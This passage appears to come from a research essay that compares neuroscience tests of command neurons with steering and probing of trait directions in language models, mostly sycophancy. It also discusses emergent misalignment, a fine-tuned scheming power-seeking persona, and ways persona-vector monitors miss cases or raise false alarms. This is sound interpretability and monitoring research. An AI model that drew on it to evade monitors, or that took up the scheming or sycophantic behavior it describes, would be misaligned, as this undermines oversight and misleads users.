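The experimenter controls P but usually knows only part of B. Grace Lindsay makes this point in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, using the example of neuromodulators, chemicals that can drastically change how a circuit responds. If these chemicals differ between two laboratories' animals, activating the same cells could produce a behavior in one laboratory but not the other.

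Anderson and Sternberg reply that geneticists use "necessary" and "sufficient" as shorthand for the results of two kinds of experiment. No biologist who calls a gene sufficient means that it would work in a test tube of water. They are probably right that specialists understand this. But the shorthand leaves out B, which contains most of the behavior according to the trigger view.

The Yoshiharas also think that the strict phrase "necessary and sufficient" has led biologists to overlook real control points. According to Nature, they believe that biologists have failed to recognize the Mauthner cell as a command neuron because it doesn't meet the criteria. The blog post *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (Neurocritic, 2018) reports that they count three neurons that do, one each in the lobster, *Aplysia* and the fruit fly. The Yoshiharas would rather call parts "indispensable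 and inducing". "Inducing" is an improvement because it doesn't imply that nothing else is needed. But a part can induce a behavior in the laboratory and have little to do with it otherwise, so showing that a part is inducing doesn't show what it normally does.

In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin (2017) objects more broadly that neuroscientists take for granted that neural circuits mainly explain behavior. He also thinks students learn what counts as an explanation by seeing necessity and sufficiency treated as the standard of proof.

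### A relay that passes both tests

A hypothetical animal withdraws from a touch unless it is too hungry to stop feeding. Its neuron A fires if the strength of the touch minus the level of hunger is above 5. A excites neuron B, B excites neuron C, and C drives the muscles. With a touch of 8 and a hunger of 1, the difference is 7, so the animal withdraws. With the same touch and a hunger of 6, the difference is 2, so it keeps feeding.

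A researcher who studies only B will find that it meets all three of Kupfermann and Weiss's criteria, even though it only relays a signal, as a motor neuron does. A and C would meet them too, so the researcher could label all three as command neurons for one movement without knowing which one weighs touch against hunger.

Recording the input to each cell would help tell A from B. A's input changes with hunger even when A does not fire, while B receives no input until A fires. By this standard, the crayfish's lateral giant looks more like A, because feeding affects whether it reaches its threshold.

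Parker (2022), in *Neurobiological reduction*, describes small circuits that mislead researchers in other ways. In one, a neuron x₁ excites an output cell and three other neurons, which excite the same output cell. Suppose the output cell needs 4 units of input and each of the four neurons supplies 1. Stimulating x₁ also activates the other three, so the output cell fires. Silencing x₁ removes their drive, so the output stops. The neuron passes both tests even though it directly supplies only a quarter of the input. DNp09 may have a similar role in walking.

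Experiments on groups of cells are also ambiguous. Anderson and Sternberg point out that when researchers activate and silence the same population, different cells within it may be responsible for the two results. They say this could be true even of a single pair of neurons that controls feeding in fruit flies. Activating one might be enough to start feeding, while stopping it might require silencing both. They would call such cells necessary and sufficient "as a population", which is accurate but doesn't identify what each cell does.

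### Why silencing can mislead

Silencing isn't necessarily safer than stimulation. It adds no artificial signal, but the sudden loss of a normal signal can also put the rest of the brain into an unusual state.

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, compared temporary silencing with permanent lesions in rats and songbirds. The rats had learned a task that required a particular pattern of movements, and the birds sang their learned courtship song. Temporarily silencing the rats' motor cortex or a forebrain area in the birds called Nif severely disrupted these skills. Yet both skills recovered without treatment after permanent lesions of the same areas.

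If the researchers had used only temporary silencing, they might have concluded that both skills required these areas. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* reports that silencing the first area in the songbirds disturbed the activity of a second area downstream, and that the song returned once the second area had readjusted. Suddenly silencing an area can therefore disrupt a skill that doesn't require that area.

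However, Neurocritic (2015), in *This week in neuroblunders*, quotes the finding that some of the birds' first songs after the lesion were severely degraded, so a researcher who tested the birds immediately could reach a different conclusion from one who waited. Similarly, *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* reports that the effects of losing the auditory cortex are often worst soon afterward, and that performance can keep changing for a long time.

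Recovery doesn't prove that a part was unimportant either. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023), Torok, Luebbert and colleagues permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit that zebra finches need for singing. This severely disrupted the song for about two months. The song then recovered, although the circuit's activity had only partly returned to normal. During such a slow recovery, the circuit could have changed so that it produced the song in a new way.

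Another part may also take over when one is lost. *Methods matter* discusses two areas of the primate brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Stimulating either one produces a rapid eye movement. Destroying one causes only a temporary impairment, but destroying both causes a lasting one.

Removing a neuron sometimes has no visible effect because two changes cancel out. In another of Parker's circuits, one neuron inhibits two output cells, and the second output cell inhibits the first. Suppose removing the neuron takes away 3 units of inhibition from the first output cell, but the second cell becomes more active and adds 3 units. The first cell's activity stays the same, and a researcher who recorded only that cell would wrongly conclude that the neuron had no influence on it.

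Bence Ölveczky, who led the work on rats and songbirds, says in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) that researchers need to be more careful as their tools become more precise. One way to be careful is to compare sudden and lasting removal. If a behavior disappears at once and returns within days, the rest of the circuit probably relies on the missing part's signal but can learn to work without it.

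Ablating a direction from a language model is more like temporary silencing than a permanent lesion, because the later layers can't readjust while the model runs. They may fail because they have never received activations with that component missing, even if the component contains nothing about the trait.

### Activity inside and outside the natural range

A brain uses only a small share of the activity patterns its neurons could produce. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, call the patterns that occur during a given task its *intrinsic manifold*. Suppose two neurons always fire at equal rates, so their natural states include (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Raising both rates from 1 to 3 keeps the neurons on the manifold, but raising only the first produces (3, 1), which is off the manifold even though each neuron is firing at a rate it often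 reaches.

Their analogy is a Martian who studies a clock by moving its atoms. Moving atoms at random would mostly damage the clock. The Martian would learn more by turning a whole cogwheel, which keeps the wheel's atoms in place relative to one another.

The distinction matters most when an experiment has no effect. If imposing a natural pattern of activity doesn't change the behavior, either those neurons are active during the behavior without causing it, or they can't cause it without other neurons. An unnatural, or off-manifold, pattern might fail for the same reasons, but it might also fail because the neurons normally control the behavior through a different pattern. Jazayeri and Afraz therefore count null results from off-manifold perturbations among the least informative.

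One example comes from the premotor cortex of mice, which helps prepare movements. Silencing it on one side of the brain did not affect how selectively its neurons prepared for particular movements. Silencing it on both sides strongly disrupted that selectivity, even after the researchers accounted for the larger volume of tissue silenced. The two sides are closely coupled, and one can compensate for the other.

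An unnatural pattern can also have effects the system would never produce by itself. When researchers stimulated the human retina at a scale close to the width of a single light-sensing cone cell, people reported a wide range of colors, including some they had never seen before.

Unnatural activity can also produce natural behavior. Stimulating the primary visual cortex makes people see unfamiliar flashes of light, which suggests that the activity doesn't match anything the eyes normally cause. Yet strong enough stimulation produces a reflexive movement toward where the flash appears to be. So normal walking in a stimulated fly doesn't show that its neurons were firing normally.

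According to Jazayeri and Afraz, a specific effect from off-manifold stimulation still suggests that the neurons contain something that controls the behavior, and that the natural activity patterns the stimulation violated were not essential to it. An activation experiment can therefore identify a control point without reproducing its normal activity, but it is then a poor guide to that activity.

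### Steering a model outside its usual range

A trait direction comes from natural activations, so a small step along it may keep a model's activations within their usual range. In the earlier example, the average activation was (2, 2, 3) for neutral responses and (5, 2, 7) for sycophantic ones, which gave v = (3, 0, 4). Adding v once to the neutral average gives the sycophantic average. Adding it four times, which Vennemeyer and colleagues considered a strong intervention, gives (14, 2, 19), far beyond both averages.

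A researcher can measure how unusual the result is along the direction:

z = (h'·u − m)/s

h' and u are as before, m is the average component along u in natural sycophantic responses, and s is the standard deviation of that component. In the example, m is 8.6 and the steered component is 23.6. If s is 2, then z is 7.5, so the steered component is 7.5 standard deviations above the natural average.

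A small z doesn't guarantee that the activation is natural. The component could be normal for a sycophantic reply but never occur while the model is, say, multiplying numbers. The state (3, 1) had the same problem, since each neuron's rate was normal but the combination was not.

A model's output can give indirect evidence that artificial activation has disrupted its normal behavior. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward obeying one of two conflicting instructions. Under one setting, an automatic check scored 27.6% of responses as obeying the target instruction, about twice the rate without steering. But 98.3% of all responses under that setting were repetition loops, so the researchers counted only coherent responses in their main results. Liu's experiments on single neurons had a similar limitation.

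Coherent output is weak evidence that a model's activations are normal, just as a natural-looking movement is weak evidence that a neuron is firing naturally. Lu and colleagues avoided part of this problem with activation capping, which restores a component only to a value the model often reaches.

The natural range also affects what counts as a fair control. Jazayeri and Afraz note that in a space with many dimensions, a random vector lies almost entirely outside any subspace with few dimensions. If Llama's activations vary appreciably in only 59 of 4,096 dimensions, as Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurements suggested, the part of a random vector inside those dimensions has a typical length of about:

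√(59/4,096) ≈ 0.12

That is 12% of the vector's full length. A random vector can show whether any disturbance would produce the trait, but not whether another naturally occurring kind of change would. Vetter and colleagues' control was stricter, because they chose features at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most.

### Directions that researchers can read but not use for control

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether a language model uses a distinction that affects human gambling. People tend to take more risks after a "paper" loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, and fewer after a "realized" loss, when the money has changed hands. Walsh and Barkett gave Gemma 3 4B 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was paper or realized, and subtracted the average activation for one type from the average for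 the other. The resulting direction also separated the two types in new prompts, including some written by a different model.

They then steered the model on 648 prompts about gambling and investment, many of which asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the wager was zero at all four strengths they tried toward "realized" and at the one they tried toward "paper". The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs in both directions, which looks more like the effect of a general disturbance than of the distinction between "realized" and "paper".

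This null result has some weaknesses. About a quarter of the prompts dropped out of each comparison because the model's answer was invalid with steering, without it, or both. In a separate check, the model labeled each scenario "realized" or "paper". Steering toward "realized" raised the share of that label only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. That check used a slightly different vector, and some prompts contained the instructions twice. Still, a vector that barely changes the model's judgment of whether a loss is realized may not be affecting the model's representation of that fact. If so, its failure to change wagers would be weak evidence about how the model normally chooses them.

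A simpler explanation is that, although the direction reliably indicated what the prompt said about the loss, Gemma may never have used that information to choose its wager. In the recordings, a larger difference along the direction within matched pairs of prompts did not predict a larger difference in the wager (the correlation was 0.07). If Gemma did not use the information, the direction normally had no influence on the wager for steering to reproduce.

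The experiment by Balp-Straffon and colleagues is a harder case because their directions predicted the model's own behavior. They gave models conflicting instructions in the system prompt, which usually comes from the developer, and in the user's message. For example, the system prompt might require JSON, a structured data format, while the user asked for plain prose. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. A probe applied to its activations just before it answered could predict which instruction it would follow with up to 97% accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the instructions scored 80%.

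The researchers then steered the model on four types of conflict. Without steering, it followed the system prompt in 13.2% of its coherent responses. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to 15.6%. Steering with the average of four probes, each trained on one type of conflict, raised it to 53.0%. At a lower strength, steering with the individual probes gave rates between 11% and 26%, while steering with their average gave 39.5%.

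A direction can be good for prediction and bad for control because a probe benefits from any reliable indicator, including one that has no influence on the outcome. A fuel gauge predicts when a car will stop, but moving the needle doesn't add fuel. The best-separating direction in this study came from the formula:

v = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for the two outcomes, and Σ describes how activations vary within each outcome. If the entries vary independently, the formula divides the difference between the averages in each entry by that entry's variance. Suppose the averages differ by (4, 1) and the variances are 16 and 0.25. The formula gives (0.25, 4), which points almost entirely along the second entry because that entry varies less. If later layers depend only on the first entry, adding this vector will have very little effect.

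Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not show that this is why their best-separating direction failed. Their explanation for the average's success is also incomplete, because a single probe trained on all four conflicts pointed in nearly the same direction as the average but steered less well. They suggest that conflicts with large differences in activation dominated that probe. They tested steering on one model, and even the average had little effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and instruction order. But the results are enough to show that a probe's accuracy is a poor way to choose a steering direction.

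These findings limit what researchers can conclude when persona vectors predict behavior. A direction's activity may predict a trait because the direction contributes to the trait, or because both depend on something else.

### When natural and artificial activity agree

Artificial stimulation sometimes produces activity close to the natural kind. Most of the neurons that Braun and colleagues activated through DNp09 were also active when the fly walked spontaneously. Jazayeri and Afraz give several examples from other animals. In monkey visual area MT, neurons that respond to the same direction of motion lie close together, so even a fairly crude electric current can raise their activity together, much as a moving object would.

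Other experiments produced specific, predicted effects that a general disturbance would be unlikely to cause. When researchers disturbed the auditory cortex of rats that were distinguishing sounds, the rats performed worse. But stimulating only the neurons that project from there to the striatum, a deeper part of the brain, biased the rats' choices in the direction predicted by the sound frequencies to which those neurons respond most strongly. In songbirds, cooling an area called HVC slowed the song without changing its overall pattern, as expected if HVC controls the song's timing.

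Memory research shows how recording which cells are active during learning can guide activation and silencing tests. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) reviews experiments on the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only a few cells are active at a time. Activating most of it impairs a mouse's memory. But when researchers mark the cells that are active while the mouse learns something and later activate only those, about 4–6% of the total, the mouse behaves as if it remembers. Silencing the whole area impairs learning but not recall. Silencing the 6–9% of cells that were active during learning impairs both, while silencing a similar share of randomly chosen active cells does not.

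Without the recordings, researchers might have concluded that the dentate gyrus isn't needed for recall and that activating it only does harm. Denny and colleagues list three conditions for identifying cells that store part of a memory. The cells must be active during learning, removing them must impair the memory, and reactivating them must evoke it. These closely match Kupfermann and Weiss's conditions for a command neuron.

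A calculation with invented numbers shows why agreement among these tests is stronger than any single result. Suppose 10% of the candidates that researchers test are genuine control points in normal behavior. A genuine one passes each test 90% of the time, and any other candidate passes 30% of the time. The probability that a candidate is genuine after it passes only the activation test is:

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

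If it passes recording, activation and removal, the probability is:

0.1 × 0.9³ / (0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.3³) = 75%

The improvement depends on the tests giving misleading results for different reasons. A cell that is active during walking but doesn't cause it may pass the recording test, but should fail the others. A cell that causes walking only under extreme stimulation may pass the activation test, but removing it should have no effect. A relay like neuron B passes every test for the same reason, so agreement among the tests doesn't make a cell less likely to be a relay.

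For a trait direction, steering and a probe can also agree by accident. Suppose the direction v is the sum of two vectors, p and q, where later layers respond to p and q only accompanies the trait. Steering with v would work because of p, and a probe along v could predict the trait because of q. Both tests would succeed, but each would give evidence about only one part of v.

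## How far the comparison holds for language models, and which tests it suggests

Researchers who study artificial networks often compare their interventions with optogenetics. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah lists reasons why artificial networks are easier to study than brains. One is that anyone with a copy of a network can easily silence or activate any of its neurons, whereas neuroscientists need tools such as optogenetics. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), Ku, Campbell and colleagues extend the comparison to *activation patching*, which replaces activations at one place in a network with others, and to changing the features of a sparse autoencoder. They argue that researchers need such interventions to study language models, as they do to study brains, because recordings alone cannot establish causes. They add that this work has often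 traced complex behaviors to many parts acting together.

Other researchers take warnings from neuroscience. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) objects that many studies find a part that affects a behavior and treat that as an explanation of the behavior, and it cites Gomez-Marin's criticism of the same habit in neuroscience. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the songbirds that recovered their song after a permanent lesion with language models that have lost some attention heads. Some later layers of the model respond differently when the usual signal is missing, which partly makes up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. This happens within a single run, without any learning.

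*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a study of a very small model (3 million parameters), makes the closest comparison with developmental biology. Across four training runs, different attention heads ended up doing the same tasks, but the overall structures were strikingly similar, and the paper likens them to a body plan. The comparison is about how structure forms and doesn't involve a single part that triggers the process.

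No published work appears to compare a trait direction with a command neuron or a master regulator gene. A trait direction differs from both in several ways that affect what such a comparison can support.

### How a direction differs from a neuron or a gene

Experimenters do not choose where a neuron's boundary lies, but they can divide an activation space into directions in many ways. In two dimensions, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) can describe every activation, and so can (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders can disagree about individual features while agreeing about the subspaces they occupy. This weakens the claim that one particular vector is the trait, though the trait could still have its own subspace. The view that the vector is a trigger is less affected, because an artificial push can start a program the system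 already has. For example, IPTG flipped the toggle in Gardner and colleagues' bacteria even though the bacteria did not make IPTG themselves.

Timing also differs. One spike in a crayfish's lateral giant sets off a whole tail-flip, whereas researchers usually steer a model at every token. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, adds its vector throughout the response. Such an experiment cannot show whether the vector starts a program or must keep driving the behavior, as the swimmeret fibers did. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a method that adds the vector only at a chosen position in the prompt, then lets the model continue.

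An effect that continues after steering stops looks more like the result of a trigger, but a language model's output also becomes part of its input. If a reply opens with flattery, it is likely to continue with more. Researchers can check for this by giving the same opening to a fresh, unsteered copy of the model. If the copy flatters the user just as much, the text is enough to sustain the behavior.

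A fly's nervous system has an anatomical bottleneck that a language model lacks. The fly's brain controls the legs largely through relatively few descending neurons, and evolution may have favored ones that can start a whole behavior. A language model's residual stream has the same number of entries at every layer. When fine-tuning changes a model along a single direction, the training method may be responsible, since a rank-1 adapter can add only multiples of one vector. Drake and Eberstadt's model moved toward the persona direction when they trained it with adapters, but not when they retrained all its weights. A single direction in a fine-tuned model is therefore weaker evidence of a natural control point than a single pair of descending neurons in a fly.

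A vector also doesn't need special wiring to have broad effects. A descending neuron directly influences only the cells it connects to, but every later layer can read a vector in the residual stream. *From Behavior to Mechanism* adds its vector at layer 40, so half the network can still read it. Changing many expressions of a trait with one vector is therefore less impressive than doing so with one neuron, and weaker evidence for a unified feature.

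The remaining difference helps researchers test all three views. Olah notes that neuroscientists soon lose access to any neuron they study, while different laboratories can examine the same artificial network. Researchers can also rerun the network. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the model always writes its highest-scoring token, so any difference between two runs comes from the strength of the steering. A run at zero strength tests whether the researchers' copy still behaves like the system that gave the original responses.

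Exact reruns matter most for testing necessity. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that patching shows only that a part is sufficient to change the output. To claim that the part was necessary, researchers have to know whether a specific response would have been different without it. They cannot replay a fly's decision to walk with one neuron missing, but they can rerun a model on the same prompt without the part, provided they specify what else stays fixed.

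### Five tests

The experiments on neurons and genes suggest five tests of a trait direction. The three views predict different results, although a single test rarely rules one out:

| Test | Unified feature | Trigger | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the dose | The trait grows gradually | The trait switches on past a threshold | One direction has little effect at natural strength |
| Block later parts | The trait stops when later layers lose the direction | The trait continues once the program has started | Blocking one part weakens the trait, and blocking several stops it |
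| Change the context or model | The trait keeps its character | The receiver supplies the details or fails to respond | Only fragments appear where other parts are missing |
| Compare with spontaneous activity | The direction is active whenever the trait appears | The direction may be active only at the start | Different combinations of directions are active each time |
| Separate the expressions | They rise and fall together | They start together, but changes downstream can separate them | Different directions control different expressions |

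To see how the tests work together, suppose researchers extract a sycophancy direction, v, from a chat model. Without steering, the model agrees with 5% of false claims, praises 10% of weak essays and abandons 8% of its correct answers when a user objects. Steering with v raises these rates to 60%, 55% and 50%. All numbers for this model, here and later, are invented.

### Varying the dose

Doses are easier to compare when researchers measure them against the model's own activations. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steers with vectors for pleasant and unpleasant states, scaling each dose to the typical length of the residual stream and setting an upper limit. It also removes the ten directions in which activations on neutral text vary most from the vectors, and uses random vectors as controls. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* sets the steering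 strength at 0.4 times the typical activation length.

The formula in Liu's threshold study gives a cosine similarity of 0.37 between the steered activation and a steering vector that is perpendicular to the original activation and 0.4 times as long. That is higher than the similarity at which one neuron made Llama multiply instead of add, so 0.4 is not a small dose. Liu also points out that later layers rescale their input, which discards its length and keeps its direction. Each further increase of the same size in the dose changes the activation's direction less than the last. A response that levels off at high doses may therefore reflect this geometry instead of a completed switch.

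In the hypothetical model, the researchers steer at strengths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the score for agreeing with a certain false claim minus the score for disagreeing is −3.0, −2.1, −1.2, −0.3 and 0.6. This difference rises by 0.9 each time, but the model accepts the claim only at strength 4, when the difference becomes positive. The answer therefore appears to have a threshold even though the change inside the model is gradual. The result is evidence against a two-state switch, but it fits either a unified feature or one of many contributors.

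Researchers should also test steering in both directions, because a line between two emotions may not control both equally well. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a model along a line between joy and anger. Three raters who did not know which way the researchers had steered agreed that the tone had changed as intended. The joyful text was fluent, but the angry text was mostly garbled profanity.

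### Blocking the parts that receive the signal

Researchers can block a steering vector's effect on a later part of the model by running the model without steering, saving that part's output, and inserting it into the steered run. That part's output is then the same as it would be without steering, while the vector still affects the rest of the model.

Suppose the researchers steer the hypothetical model at layer 20 and block one group of attention heads. Agreement with false claims falls from 60% to 12%, and backing down falls from 50% to 14%, but praise stays at 53%. Agreement and backing down therefore share a pathway that contributes little to praise. Blocking either of two other groups leaves praise above 50%, but blocking both reduces it to 13%. Each group can evidently compensate for the other, much as one side of a mouse's premotor cortex can.

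Next, the researchers remove the blocks and erase v from layer 30 onward. All three behaviors continue almost unchanged, so other activations must be carrying the effect by then. This fits the trigger view. It could also fit the unified feature view if the layers between 20 and 30 had already extracted everything they use from v, so the researchers should also erase v earlier. If the behaviors survive even when v is present for only one or two layers, that explanation becomes less convincing.

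Blocking has its own risks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) says that patching experiments assume, often without stating it, that the patch does not activate parallel circuits that are normally inactive. The compensation that Hu and colleagues describe can cause a false negative, in which a pathway looks unimportant because another one takes over as soon as it is blocked.

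### Moving the vector to other contexts and models

A vector's effects in a new setting are especially informative when that setting requires different content. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* describes a vector optimized to make a model write one piece of harmful code. The same vector made harmful answers to unrelated, open-ended questions more likely. A single coding example could not have supplied the details of those answers, so they must have come mainly from what the model had already learned. The broad effect could still come from a general variable for harmfulness, since other parts of the model would supply the details in that case too.

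Some models may not be able to respond. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* reports that changing selected neurons had little effect on base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. This resembles switching on *eyeless* in tissue that lacks the competence to respond to it. But Nous Research changed neurons instead of adding a trait direction, and the result may not apply to every trait.

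*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works on average but, even within one model, varies from prompt to prompt and is unreliable for many behaviors. Because an average can hide large differences, researchers should report the effect on each prompt, along with how close the model was to changing its answer before they intervened.

Suppose v came from English conversations about arithmetic. When the researchers add it to a German conversation about a user's poem, the model praises specific images in the poem in fluent German. The vector cannot contain that praise. In the base model, v raises agreement with false claims by only 3 percentage points, compared with 55 in the chat model. Chat training may have created the program that v triggers, or it may only have connected v to an existing one. Finding a different vector that makes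 the base model sycophantic would support the second explanation.

### Comparing steered and spontaneous activity

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common kinds of intervention and found that all of them moved activations away from their natural distribution. Their mathematical example shows how easily this can happen. If the natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from the center.

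Pushing activations outside their natural range does no harm if the difference doesn't affect later layers. The danger is that the unnatural state may activate a hidden pathway that happens to produce the predicted behavior, so that a mechanism the model does not normally use seems to confirm the researchers' hypothesis. Grant and colleagues emphasize that the harm depends on the claim. Researchers can still show that a vector can control a model if it acts through an artificial pathway, but such a pathway undermines a claim about how the model usually behaves.

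One remedy is to follow the shape of the model's natural activity. Goodfire's *Manifold steering* studies concepts such as weekdays, months and ages, and compares steering in a straight line with steering along the curve on which the model represents them. If two opposite months are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) on a circle, a straight path between them passes through (0, 0), which represents no month, while a path around the circle passes only through natural states.

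Another test is whether text input alone can produce the steered state. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searches for text that, when added to the end of a prompt, produces activations like those from a steering vector. For a vector that makes a model answer in German, the added text reproduced the behavior almost perfectly and transferred well to other prompts and models. The match was weaker for another behavior. A successful search shows that the behavior can be produced without changing the activations directly, though the text it finds may be unlike anything a user would write.

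The researchers collect 100 replies in which the hypothetical model agreed with a false claim without any steering. Activity along v was unusually high in 70 of them. Returning this activity to its level in honest replies corrects 35 of those 70 and 2 of the other 30. The remaining 63 stay sycophantic. So v contributes to spontaneous agreement, but most cases do not depend on it, as the shared-control view predicts.

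### Separating the expressions of a trait

Fine-tuning can show whether two seemingly related traits always occur together. *Probing power seeking in LLMs* describes training Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on 6,000 examples of a scheming, power-seeking persona in a workplace. The model also sought power in other settings but showed relatively little emergent misalignment. If a single variable controlled bad character, the training should have increased both. This result counts only against the broadest version of the unified view, because power-seeking may be a unified trait of its own.

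*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) compares two expressions of an injected emotion, the tone of the model's answers and its report of its own state. In just six of 20 comparisons involving sadness and fear, the steered model named the emotion more often than an unsteered model that read its answers. The emotion could therefore affect the writing without appearing in the report. But for fear in Qwen 2.5 7B, at one dose, the steered model named the emotion 37.2% of the time and the reader named it 7.5% of the time. The model may also lack the ability to report its state, in which case a missing report would be weak evidence about whether one variable underlies the emotion.

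*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses a more direct design. The researchers extract a vector for each of two behaviors, steer with one vector, and measure the other behavior. They then remove the first vector's component along the second and repeat the test. If steering still changes the other behavior, the overlap between the vectors cannot explain the connection, which must arise in later layers.

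Suppose the hypothetical researchers extract separate vectors for agreement and praise. Steering with the agreement vector raises agreement to 62% and praise to 40%. After they remove its overlap with the praise vector, agreement still reaches 58%, but praise reaches only 14%, close to its normal 10%. The original direction v therefore probably combined at least two controls, which matches the blocking test, where agreement and praise used different pathways. This imaginary model is best described as having one trigger-like control for agreement and backing down and another for praise, which together don't account for all the sycophancy that occurs without steering.

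### A good lever can be a poor detector

A trait direction can be used to change a model's behavior or to detect the trait. Experiments have shown that some directions predict behavior without controlling it. A direction that acts as a trigger can have the opposite problem, controlling behavior without reliably predicting it, because it may become inactive after starting a program, or the program may start by a different route.

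In the hypothetical model, intervening on v strongly affects the behavior, yet a detector based on v would miss 30 of every 100 cases of spontaneous agreement with false claims. It would also raise false alarms. Suppose 2% of 10,000 replies are sycophantic in this way, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 140 of the 200 sycophantic replies and 490 of the 9,800 others, so only about 22% of its 630 warnings would be correct.

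How well a steering vector works depends partly on when researchers record the activations used to make it. In tests on three models and four kinds of task, *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the steering method the same and changed only the source of the vector. The strongest vectors came from moments when the model was about to produce or continue the behavior, and it was not enough for the behavior to appear somewhere in the text. A direction that indicates flattery in a passage may therefore differ from one that makes the model flatter someone.

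There is also evidence that one direction can do both jobs. Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, a post on the method of Chen and colleagues, reports that a persona vector becomes active before the model responds and predicts which trait the response will show. That would give a monitor time to intervene. But the test used system prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait, so the vector may partly have detected the instruction. A harder test would be whether the vector predicts sycophancy that nobody requested.

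*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) extracted representations of more than 500 concepts and used them for both steering and monitoring. Its monitors, however, combined features from many layers and used an additional model trained to interpret them. Even when both tasks draw on the same representations, monitoring may require reading more of them than steering requires changing.

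A monitor also has to track features that become less active, which it would miss if it looked only for a "toxic persona." OpenAI found several features that had weakened in misaligned models and could make those models behave well again when researchers strengthened them. But weakening many of the most effective ones in the original model had only a limited ability to cause misalignment. Their loss alone may not produce bad behavior, so a monitor that relied only on them could raise alarms about a model that still behaved well.

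The main risk in training is that it removes a trigger but leaves the program intact. Suppose developers train the hypothetical model until steering with v no longer makes it agree with false claims. They could then use the optimization method from the one-shot experiments to search for a new vector that does. If steering moderately with the new vector raises agreement to 58%, the program is probably still there, and training has only removed one way of triggering it. If repeated searches fail, the program may be gone, but the developers would still need to test ordinary conversations for sycophancy that no single direction controls.
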